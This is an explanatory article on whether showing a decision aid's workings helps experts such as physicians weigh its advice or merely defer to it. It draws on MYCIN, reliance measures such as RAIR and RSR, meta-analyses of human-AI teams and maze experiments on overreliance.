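# Does showing how a decision aid works help experts question its advice?

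## What it means to show a decision aid's workings and to reflect on its advice

A decision aid is software that gives a prediction, diagnosis or recommendation to the person making a decision. Doctors, pilots and case workers use such software and remain responsible for what they decide. A common proposal is to show them how the software reached its output, in the hope that they will judge the advice instead of deferring to it. Whether this works depends on what the software shows and what the professional does with it.

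Suppose a physician in an emergency department is reading the chest X-ray of a 70-year-old woman who is short of breath, and must decide whether to start antibiotics. A decision aid has processed the same X-ray, together with her age, temperature and white-cell count from the hospital record, and displays "pneumonia, 82%". Next to the figure is a heat map, a copy of the X-ray with a red patch over a hazy area at the base of the right lung.

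Suppose the advice is wrong. The haze is fluid from heart failure, the X-ray also shows an enlarged heart, and the white-cell count is high because the patient takes steroid tablets. The physician's medical training covers everything in this case. The physician is a domain expert, meaning a user trained in the subject of the decision (here medicine) but usually not in machine learning.

### What the software can show

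Transparency means making a system's inputs, workings, reasons, uncertainty or limits visible to its user. One part of this is explanation, which is information shown with an output to tell the user why the system produced it. The heat map is an explanation, but the 82% is not, because it gives only the system's uncertainty.

The simplest way for a decision aid to show its workings is to list its inputs. If the list includes the patient's white-cell count, the physician knows that the estimate used it and can ask whether it should have.

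Designers can also use a readable model, one whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as a score that adds points for age, fever and white-cell count. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, classes linear and logistic regression, decision trees and rule-based systems as explainable by design. She also distinguishes global explanations of the whole model from local explanations of a single prediction. A physician assessing one patient mostly sees local explanations.

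The neural network that processes the film is not readable in this way, so its developers add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the output. The heat map is a type of post-hoc explanation called feature attribution, which scores how much each region of the image, or each input, contributed to the output. LIME, a feature attribution method, fits a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases close to the patient's, and takes the scores from the simple model. Hildt points out that such an approximation may not accurately represent the inner workings of the original.

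A decision aid can also show similar past cases, such as five earlier films with their confirmed diagnoses. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, work by looking up similar cases. With a neural network, the five films would be added after the model had produced its output. A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "had the white-cell count been lower, the estimate would have been 55%". For this patient, it may be the most useful line on the screen, because the physician knows that steroids raise the count.

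If the confidence figure is well calibrated, about 82 of every 100 patients given an estimate of 82% have pneumonia and about 18 do not. A doctor cannot tell from the figure which group this patient is in. A list of the model's known limits can help a little more. For example, a note that the developers trained the model on X-rays of standing patients could give the doctor a reason to question the estimate if this patient was X-rayed lying in bed.

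### What counts as reflection

Reflection here means deliberately weighing a piece of advice, its grounds and the alternatives before deciding. The idea owes most to the American philosopher John Dewey, who in 1933 defined reflective thinking as "active, persistent and careful consideration" of something a person believes or claims to know, in light of the grounds for it and the conclusions it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* traces the same wording to the first edition of his book, published more than twenty years earlier.

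In *How We Think*, Dewey (1910) contrasted beliefs that people accept without considering the grounds with beliefs that they accept because they have examined them. He held that examination begins with perplexity or doubt and continues as a search for facts that would confirm or overturn the first idea. In one of his examples, a physician whose patient seems to have typhoid works out what else should be present if it is typhoid, and then looks for it. Dewey summarized this kind of thinking as "judgment suspended during further inquiry". He thought the suspense was unpleasant and that the easiest way to end it was to accept any suggestion that seemed plausible.

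In the X-ray case, the decision aid supplies the suggestion, but the physician still has to carry out the inquiry. This could mean asking whether the patient has a cough, as expected with pneumonia, or why the heart is so large. Dewey also held that it is useless to tell people to think when nothing in particular puzzles them, so it matters that an explanation can either create doubt or remove it. A red patch over the patient's shoulder would make most physicians pause, while one over a hazy area of lung removes doubt whether or not the diagnosis is right.

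Donald Schön, who studied how professionals work, was interested in reflection during a task. The practitioner in his book *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) allows himself "surprise, puzzlement, or confusion", considers the assumptions that have so far been implicit in his behaviour, and tries something that changes both his understanding and the situation. Schön called this reflection-in-action. An introduction to his interview with Bennett, in *Bringing Design to Software*, describes it as a shift that happens when a surprise interrupts skilled, practised performance. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Questions*, apply Dewey's definition of reflection and Schön's account of when it happens to work with decision aids, and propose software that prompts reflection by asking the user questions. Both accounts have difficulty with wrong advice that looks ordinary, because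 it causes no surprise.

Reflection is easily confused with understanding, trust or agreement. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, note that most papers that evaluate explanations measure understanding, trust and performance. A physician may understand what the red patch on the heat map stands for and still prescribe antibiotics without considering whether the advice is right. Trust is an attitude to the system, and a physician can hold it for years without examining any one piece of advice. Agreement is only the outcome, so it doesn't show whether the physician reflected. A physician who reflects will often agree because the advice is often right, and one who rejects every alert out of irritation has not reflected.

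The distinction between attitude and behaviour also separates some terms that writers tend to confuse. Overtrust is the attitude of believing a system is more reliable than it is. Overreliance and underreliance are behaviours, the first being to accept wrong advice and the second to reject right advice. A physician who overtrusts the decision aid does no harm when its advice is correct. An exhausted colleague who doesn't think highly of it may still accept its figure of 82% when that is wrong, because accepting is quicker. Experimenters who know the correct answers can count overreliance and underreliance directly, but they have to infer overtrust from what people report or do.

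### From MYCIN to models that nobody can read

The proposal is older than the neural network in the example. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them, using if-then rules from medical experts. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging tool. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the rule the program was evaluating, written in the programming language Lisp. The group then realised that showing physicians the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions. Randall Davis later expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW.

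*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, first published in 1977) reproduces a sample consultation with MYCIN. When the program prompts the physician to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the physician types WHY. MYCIN lists the organism's gram stain, rod shape and response to oxygen, which it has already established, and then displays the rule it is trying to apply. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", 0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. A second WHY moves up a level, to the goal of identifying the organism, while HOW moves down. When the physician enters HOW for the response to oxygen, MYCIN cites another rule. For the gram stain, it replies that the physician entered the result earlier in the session.

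MYCIN's explanations were good for finding errors because the physician could trace a conclusion to a particular rule or typed answer, and the rule on the screen was the one the program had used. But the rules did not contain the medical knowledge that explains why a conclusion follows from its conditions. A specialist could supply that knowledge from memory, but the retrospective describes the gap as most serious in teaching, where the user cannot be expected to know the rules already.

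The MYCIN group listed five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The retrospective credits a 1973 essay by G. Anthony Gorry, who had worked on a program for diagnosing kidney failure at MIT. Gorry wanted a program to identify the steps and facts behind a deduction so that experts could correct them and improve the program. The MYCIN group extended the idea to physicians who would only use the program. They argued that physicians carry moral and legal responsibility for acting on the advice, and so must understand it and must sometimes be persuaded that it is appropriate. The aims of correction and persuasion are compatible as long as the advice is right. When it is wrong, as for the patient with heart failure, a more persuasive explanation is worse because it makes the physician more likely to accept the advice.

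Physicians themselves wanted explanations badly. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a survey first published in 1981, collected answers from 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing, and 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated physicians who had not. They rated 15 possible demands on a consultation program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). A selection of the average ratings shows the order of their priorities:

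| Demand on the program | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

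The physicians would tolerate a program that was sometimes wrong if it gave its reasons. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that they would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate, and recommended explanations in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". Teach and Shortliffe admitted that they could not generalise with certainty from their narrow sample to the country's physicians. More importantly, the survey recorded what physicians wanted from programs, many of them imaginary, and did not test whether an explanation helped anyone catch a wrong diagnosis.

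Machine learning revived the question and made it harder. MYCIN's developers could translate its rules into English, but a deep neural network contains no such rules. Hildt cites Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the user's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the algorithm. Research on explainable AI mainly addresses complexity. A domain expert may face all three at once, and even a model that a statistician finds readable can be opaque to a physician.

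One trial shows why developers hope that explanations will help. In Copenhagen, researchers built a neural network that analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher, without giving reasons, when it detected a likely cardiac arrest. Hildt reports that the model recognised cardiac arrests faster than the dispatchers did and missed fewer of them. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers without them. They seem largely to have disregarded the alerts, which would be underreliance whenever an alert was right. Hildt thinks the lack of an explanation could have contributed, but she also says that no study has investigated the reasons and that the fairly high number of false alerts is another possible one. An explanation that simply made dispatchers more willing to follow alerts would have helped when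 the alerts were correct and done harm when they were false. The proposal is that explanations will instead help experts judge which advice to follow.

### The steps from explanation to a better decision

For an explanation to rescue a decision from wrong advice, several things have to happen in order. The explanation must first contain some trace of the error. After that the work falls to the user, and each step can fail:

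1. The user attends to the explanation. A physician near the end of a shift may read "pneumonia, 82%" and never look at the heat map.
2. The user understands it. The red patch marks the region that contributed most to the estimate, but it is natural to read it as the place where the disease is.
3. The user compares it with their own knowledge. This is difficult for a physician who looked at the heat map before examining the film and has formed no separate view.
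4. The user notices a fault. The red patch lies over tissue that really does look abnormal. The clue is that the heart is left unmarked, and people easily overlook what is absent.
5. The user changes the decision. The physician may suspect heart failure and still prescribe antibiotics, because it feels safer than having to defend a departure from a recorded 82%.

Experiments have found that explanations can fail in more than one way. Fischer and colleagues cite some studies in which users often did not take explanations into account, and others in which explanations made users more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

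Even a user who is fairly reliable at each of the five steps can fail to correct most errors. Suppose the error is visible in the explanation and the user succeeds at each step 80% of the time, given success at the earlier steps. The chance of reaching a corrected decision is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. Now suppose a physician sees 100 patients, and the aid gives each a diagnosis with a well-calibrated 82% chance of being correct. If the physician would otherwise have accepted every diagnosis, the explanation would lead them to correct about 6 of the 18 wrong ones.

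A physician who looks for faults may also see one that is not there, for instance when the heat map looks odd but the diagnosis is correct. If the physician rejects only 5% of the correct diagnoses among the remaining 82 patients for this reason, about 4 patients with pneumonia lose the benefit of good advice, and the net gain falls to about 2 decisions in 100. These rates are invented, and a missed pneumonia does not do the same amount of harm as an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

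## How to tell reflection from deference

An experimenter who counted only correct decisions in the calculation above would see a gain of about 2 in 100, but would not know that the physician had changed her mind about 10 patients. To tell whether a display makes people reflect on advice or defer to it, meaning follow it without weighing it, experimenters need to know which advice people accepted and what they would have decided without it.

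### What ratings and accuracy leave out

Questionnaires are the easiest measure to collect, but a physician could rate a decision aid's heat map as clear and useful whether or not she checked the diagnosis. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Most of the studies also asked participants for ratings, commonly of their confidence, trust or understanding, or of the system's usefulness. Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings do not necessarily show whether users rely on a system appropriately.

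People's stated trust in a system is only loosely related to what they do. In an online study of 300 people, *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found that reported trust correlated only weakly with how often people agreed with the system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between people's self-rated reliance and their tendency to follow the advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In the same study, self-rated reliance was higher among people who made more use of the explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence. The users who check most could therefore get the lowest trust scores on a questionnaire.

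Experimenters can also measure behaviour directly. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the system's answer. Both measure how often people follow advice, regardless of whether it was right.

Average accuracy, the measure used in 16 of the 22 studies in the review, doesn't distinguish reflection from deference, because people can raise their accuracy by copying the aid. If a physician alone is right in 70% of cases and the aid is right in 80%, she gains ten percentage points by accepting its every answer without looking at the X-rays.

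### Two fractions for two kinds of disagreement

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use a procedure from psychological research on advice. The person gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the first answer and the advice are the same, and Schemmer and colleagues leave these out. If the physician and the aid both say pneumonia and she stays with pneumonia, nobody can tell whether she relied on the aid or on herself. The other four are these:

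| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Adopted right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected right advice (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a right answer (overreliance) |

Two fractions summarise them. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those in which the person was first right and the advice was wrong. With the formulas that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces from Schemmer and colleagues, put into words, they are:

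RAIR = cases in which the person adopted the right advice ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the advice was right

RSR = cases in which the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the advice was wrong

Suppose a physician decides for each of 100 patients whether they have pneumonia. Her first answer is right for 70 and wrong for 30. The aid is right in 20 of the 30 cases she got wrong, and wrong in 10 of the 70 she got right. In the other 70 cases they agree, and she keeps her answer, which is right in 60 and wrong in 10. The table compares what she does with two displays, A and B.

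| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Right answers kept, out of 10 | 10 | 2 |
| RAIR | 50% | 90% |
| RSR | 100% | 20% |
| Agreement fraction | 80% | 96% |
| Switch fraction | 33% | 87% |
| Correct final decisions | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy is the same for both displays, but the physician behaves very differently. With display B she adopts 90% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, so she hardly distinguishes between them. If she switched at random in 87% of disagreements, her RAIR would be about 87% and her RSR about 13%. The two fractions add up to about 100% for anyone who cannot tell right advice from wrong, however often they follow it. They add up to 110% for display B and 150% for display A. With display A the physician can tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but she is too reluctant to change her mind.

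*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally draws a similar distinction. It defines reliance as the probability of following a recommendation and treats difficulty in telling cases apart as a separate source of loss. Its benchmark is the payoff a rational decision-maker would expect in the same task.

The displays also differ in who suffers from the errors. With display A, the physician would have made all 20 of her final errors even without the aid. With display B, 8 of the 20 errors are in cases she had right until she saw the advice. Schemmer and colleagues consider this difference ethically important because an adviser who talks someone out of a right answer has done worse than fail to help.

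On its own, the aid is right in 80 cases, 60 in which the physician is also right and 20 in which she is wrong. Neither display therefore achieves complementary performance, in which person and system together decide better than either does alone. The number of correct decisions is 60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR. If both fractions were 80%, the physician would be right in 84 cases, more than the aid alone. If both were 100%, she would be right in 90, because she and the aid are both wrong about the other 10 patients.

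Experiments have found changes in the direction of display B. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with explanations that included examples than with ones that only scored features. RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. These ranges are wide, so the size of the trade-off is very uncertain. Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations on 200 participants and, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), found an effect on RAIR but no significant effect on RSR.

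An overall score can hide the difference between reflection and deference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one kind of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

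RAIR and RSR measure outcomes, so a good score does not prove that the person reflected. A physician could switch to the aid's answer whenever her own was a guess and keep hers whenever she felt sure. If her guesses were usually wrong, both fractions would be high, though she had never considered the aid's reasons. A low RSR can also be misleading. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no detectable pattern. If all of an aid's errors were random and it was better than the physician on average, her best policy would be to follow it every time, which would give her an RSR of zero.

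The two fractions also omit cases where the physician's first answer and the advice are the same and both are wrong. Suppose the physician first thinks the woman with heart failure has pneumonia and the aid agrees, but the heat map makes the physician look again and notice the heart. Reflection is most useful in a case like this. Schemmer and colleagues class such cases as collaboration, which their measure doesn't cover. Raees and Papangelis describe another scheme, by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, that keeps all eight combinations.

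### What each study design can show

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people for an answer before showing the advice, 4 showed the advice at once, and some did both. Showing the advice at once is closer to an emergency department where "pneumonia, 82%" is already on the screen when the physician opens the film. With this procedure, experimenters can count how often people accept wrong advice, but they don't know what each person would have answered alone. A control group without the aid provides the average unaided accuracy, but it can't identify which decisions the advice changed.

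A first answer provides that information, but it may also change behaviour, because the person has already examined the case and committed to a view. A RAIR of 60% in such an experiment may therefore not apply to a hospital where nobody records a first answer. But when Spillner and colleagues compared the two procedures, they found no evidence that a first answer reduces overreliance.

Either procedure needs many cases, because advice is usually wrong less often than it is right. Each participant in Spillner and colleagues' experiment judged 15 university students, and the advice was wrong for 4 of them. RSR uses only the cases in which the advice was wrong and the person's first answer was right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured RAIR and RSR in 46 physicians, and only 48 of their 736 decisions counted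 towards RSR.

The choice of participants matters more when asking whether explanations help experts. In 20 of the 22 reviewed studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, whom researchers can recruit in large numbers, with an average of about 309 per study. Such studies can show general tendencies, such as whether people look at an explanation or accept more advice when one is present, but not whether a physician would use her medical knowledge to find the fault. A lay person who looks at the X-ray does not know how large a heart should be, so the explanation cannot bring that knowledge to mind. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 18 papers from their review of healthcare studies because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, for example when people without medical training evaluated predictions of breast cancer.

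Many experiments also use a proxy task, an artificial exercise that stands in for a real decision. In *Guided By AI*, Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024) asked 500 crowd workers to tag social media posts about illness during an epidemic in a fictional city. Some saw only the system's suggestions, while others also saw its confidence, the most influential keyword, or both. The extra information did not change how much people used the suggestions or how much they said they trusted them. The researchers chose the task partly because crowd workers could do it without expertise, so the study does not show what a trained epidemiologist would do with the same keyword.

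The aid may be artificial too. Spillner and colleagues asked people to imagine working in a student support office and to predict which students would drop out. A real model could easily exceed 95% accuracy on this data, while people in a preliminary test reached 70%. To keep the two close, the experimenters fixed the system's accuracy at 73% and chose its errors at random. This let them compare people's responses to right and wrong advice under controlled conditions. But a working model's errors may not be random. It might repeatedly confuse one disease with another, for example, and a professional could learn to expect that. Seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the system.

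Studies of real decisions avoid these problems but have others. The Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts used real emergency calls, so its result applies directly to dispatchers at work, but it couldn't show why the alerts made so little difference. In a hospital, the correct diagnosis may emerge only weeks later or never, and experimenters can't deliberately give wrong advice about a patient awaiting treatment. Giving real physicians simulated cases with known diagnoses is a reasonable compromise. It tests medical knowledge directly, although the physicians know that no patient will be harmed.

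### The record across experiments

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 370 effects from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers. These were selected from 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the system alone, and the two together.

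Vaccaro and colleagues compared scores on different scales using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People with a system did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). The combination did worse than the better of the person or the system alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On average, the systems helped people, but the combinations did not achieve complementary performance.

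The average combines very different results. People working with a system did worse than the system alone when the system was the better of the two (−0.54), but did better than either alone when people were (0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave people systems with the same 73% accuracy for different tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the system, so they would have done better to copy it. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the system. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to rely on themselves. That would give experts an advantage, although the pooled effect was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

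Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and systems performed together. Compared with the better of the two working alone, the combination had an average effect of −0.25 in the 142 results where people saw an explanation and −0.21 in the 228 where they did not. The confidence intervals, −0.43 to −0.06 and −0.41 to −0.01, overlap almost completely. Compared with people alone, the effects were 0.62 and 0.65. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers focus less on explanations and more on matters such as how to divide a task between person and system.

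This is strong evidence against the idea that adding an explanation of any kind reliably improves decisions. It is weaker evidence about particular explanations, because the meta-analysis groups all kinds together and mostly compares different experiments with different tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that an explanation's effect depends on other features, such as the type of system, but they had too few studies to test this. The meta-analysis also measures average performance, so it can miss changes in how people use advice. If an explanation shifted every physician from the behaviour with display A to the behaviour with display B, accuracy would stay at 80% and the meta-analysis would show no effect.

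Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Almost none of these papers were in the earlier analysis. Overall, people working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 effects contributed to the second figure, because most experiments had not tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

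In this comparison, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory, since they did not correct for the number of comparisons and experiments with explanations may differ in other ways. They report no corresponding benefit over the person or the aid alone, whichever was better. Even if the explanations caused the larger gains, people may not have reflected more. The physician in the example would improve from 70% to 80% if an explanation persuaded her to accept all the aid's advice.

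## When an explanation makes advice easier to check

Some explanations may help even if the average effect is near zero. The best argument for explanations is that they can make advice easier to check. Most people know that a decision aid is sometimes wrong. On this view, they often accept wrong advice because checking it does not seem worth the time and effort, and a good explanation makes checking worthwhile. For example, a physician who would not re-read a whole brain scan may still look at one spot that the software has outlined.

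### When a check is worth the effort

A simple rule illustrates the argument. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check corrects wrong advice, L is the loss from an error, and c is the effort of checking, in the same units as L. The rule is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented.

If p is 0.1, d is 0.5 and L is 100, the expected gain from checking is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5. So a physician who follows the rule makes a check that costs 3 but skips one that costs 8. The table shows other factors that could change her choice.

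| Situation | p | d | L | Gain | Cost | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 8 | No |
| Explanation makes the check slightly quicker | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 6 | No |
| Explanation makes the check much quicker | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Explanation makes errors easier to correct | 0.1 | 0.9 | 100 | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| An error does more harm | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | 10 | 8 | Yes |

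The aid gives wrong advice about 10 of 100 patients. If each check costs 8, checking every patient costs 800 and prevents 5 errors, which is worth 500. The physician is better off skipping the checks, even though she then accepts all 10 pieces of wrong advice and an experimenter would record each as overreliance.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) names these two ways of judging her. Outcome-graded reliance, like RAIR and RSR, depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance depends on whether the person could expect the aid to outperform her. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard. If a person is right 60% of the time and an aid 99.999% of the time, they see nothing inappropriate in an unsure person following the aid, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

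The rule overstates the value of checking in one respect, because it ignores that a check can also make someone reject correct advice. Suppose this happens in 3% of the cases where the advice is correct, and that each such error also does a harm of 100. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.03 × 100 = 2.7, which reduces the gain from 5 to 2.3, so even the check that costs 3 is not worth making.

A physician may also check too little because she makes the effort while the patient suffers most of the harm from an error. If she gives that harm half its weight, the gain from checking seems to be 2.5, less than the effort of 3, so she skips a check that the patient would want. She also has to act on her own estimate of p, which an explanation can lower even when the advice is wrong.

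### Testing the idea with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested a cost-benefit account of this kind. They asked online crowd workers which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right for 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% people got alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the route to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

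Easy mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25, and hard ones 50 by 50. Participants first practised with feedback on their answers, then took the test without it. The five experiments recruited 731 people in total, with some groups counted in more than one experiment.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maze size, and whether people saw a highlighted route | 340 | The route reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with no clear effect in easy or medium ones |
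| 2 | Whether the route was highlighted or written out in words | 340 (170 new) | Overreliance was lower with highlighted routes, in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | How obvious the route made an error, in hard mazes | 286 (31 new) | Overreliance was lowest when the route changed colour after crossing a wall |
| 4 | A bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct answer, in hard mazes | 114 | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
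| 5 | The pay people would give up to have an explanation | 76 | People gave up more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for highlighted routes than for written ones |

The first experiment shows why an explanation may make no difference. A person can solve an easy maze almost as quickly as she can trace the suggested route, so the route saves her little time. In a hard maze, tracing the route is much quicker than searching for one. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. In one of these, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the calories of each ingredient, so checking it meant judging several items instead of one.

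The results for medium mazes fit the account less well. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that highlighted routes would reduce overreliance there too. They estimated a reduction of 1.74 in hard mazes (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) and 0.92 in medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08), measured on the scale of their statistical model rather than in percentage points. The interval for medium mazes includes zero, but it also includes the 1.74 estimated for hard mazes, so it does not rule out a benefit.

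The second experiment is the most informative about explanations because it changed their format but kept their content the same. The written version gave the same route as the highlighted version, but as a list of steps, such as "left, up, right", that participants had to follow on the maze. People who received it accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. A complete and accurate explanation can therefore fail to help people reject wrong suggestions if it takes too much work to apply.

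In the third experiment, part of the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw it, and each received just a few wrong suggestions. The result is also hard to apply to real decision aids, because software that could reliably mark where its own reasoning failed could usually avoid giving the wrong advice.

The fifth experiment measured how much people valued an easier check. They chose between solving a maze with only a suggestion for 100 credits, worth 5 or 10 cents, and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. After each of five choices, the number of credits offered with the explanation went up or down, towards the point where the two options seemed equally good. People gave up about 17 credits more for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than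 for a written one. This supports the view that people weigh effort against reward rather than simply deferring by habit.

The bonus in the fourth experiment corresponds to a higher L in the rule. An explanation might lower L if it makes the user feel less responsible for the outcome. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, gave 200 online participants an AI's advice on classifying prices, with or without feature attributions. To the extent that explanations made the system seem more transparent, people less often gave up a right answer for wrong advice. But transparency also increased their trust in the system's competence and shifted responsibility towards it, and both changes were associated with more such errors. Matschak and colleagues argue that people have little reason to make an effort when each decision has small personal consequences, but they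 report effects on trust and responsibility, not on effort. They varied only whether people saw explanations, so the evidence that trust and responsibility caused the errors is indirect.

The maze experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance under favourable conditions. The researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake, and the task needed no expertise. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know whether the results extend to high-stakes decisions, or to highlights that mark the influential parts of an image. They also cite a study in which clinicians had no time to engage with feature attributions for individual patients. For someone that busy, even a short explanation is hard to use.

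### Tracing a route and checking a prognosis

Fok and Weld make the stronger claim that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user check whether the advice is correct. A highlighted maze route does this, because the user can check the route against the walls without knowing how the software found it. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions may take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

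With an explanation like this, even a poor aid can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine an aid that identifies only 10% of images correctly and a person who identifies 50%. If the person can always tell when the aid is right, she accepts those answers and works out the rest herself. Her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, which is better than either alone. The calculation leaves out the effort of checking nine wrong answers for every right one.

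Suppose a decision aid estimates that a patient with heart failure has a 30% chance of dying within a year. A feature attribution gives the highest scores to her age, her kidney function and her earlier hospital stays. The physician can check that the kidney result belongs to this patient, and may catch an estimate based on a typing error. But if the inputs are correct, the physician can't tell at the bedside whether 30% is right, because the scores only show what raised the estimate. The patient's outcome after a year wouldn't settle it either, because a 30% risk is compatible with both survival and death.

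Fok and Weld likewise argue that predictions of whether someone will reoffend can't be made fully verifiable by any explanation, because the outcome depends partly on things that neither the software nor the person using it can observe.

The same type of explanation can let users verify advice in one task but not in another. Fok and Weld compare two uses of highlighted text. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace is enough to confirm where he was born. But a highlighted passage praising a film's special effects is not enough to confirm that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The user has to read the whole review, which the aid was meant to spare them.

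The explanation also has to fit the question. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route through a wall does not prove that there is no way out. When the user has to judge which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld expect that showing only the route to the recommended exit would not help much, because the user would still have to find routes to the other two. They expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, but they have not tested either prediction.

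Feature attributions can sometimes expose a mistake even though they don't verify the answer, as a red patch over the patient's shoulder would. Fok and Weld think this seldom improves decisions, for two reasons. Software often makes mistakes for plausible reasons, so the highlights look sensible. Even when the highlights look wrong, the diagnosis may be right, so the physician has to start again and saves no time.

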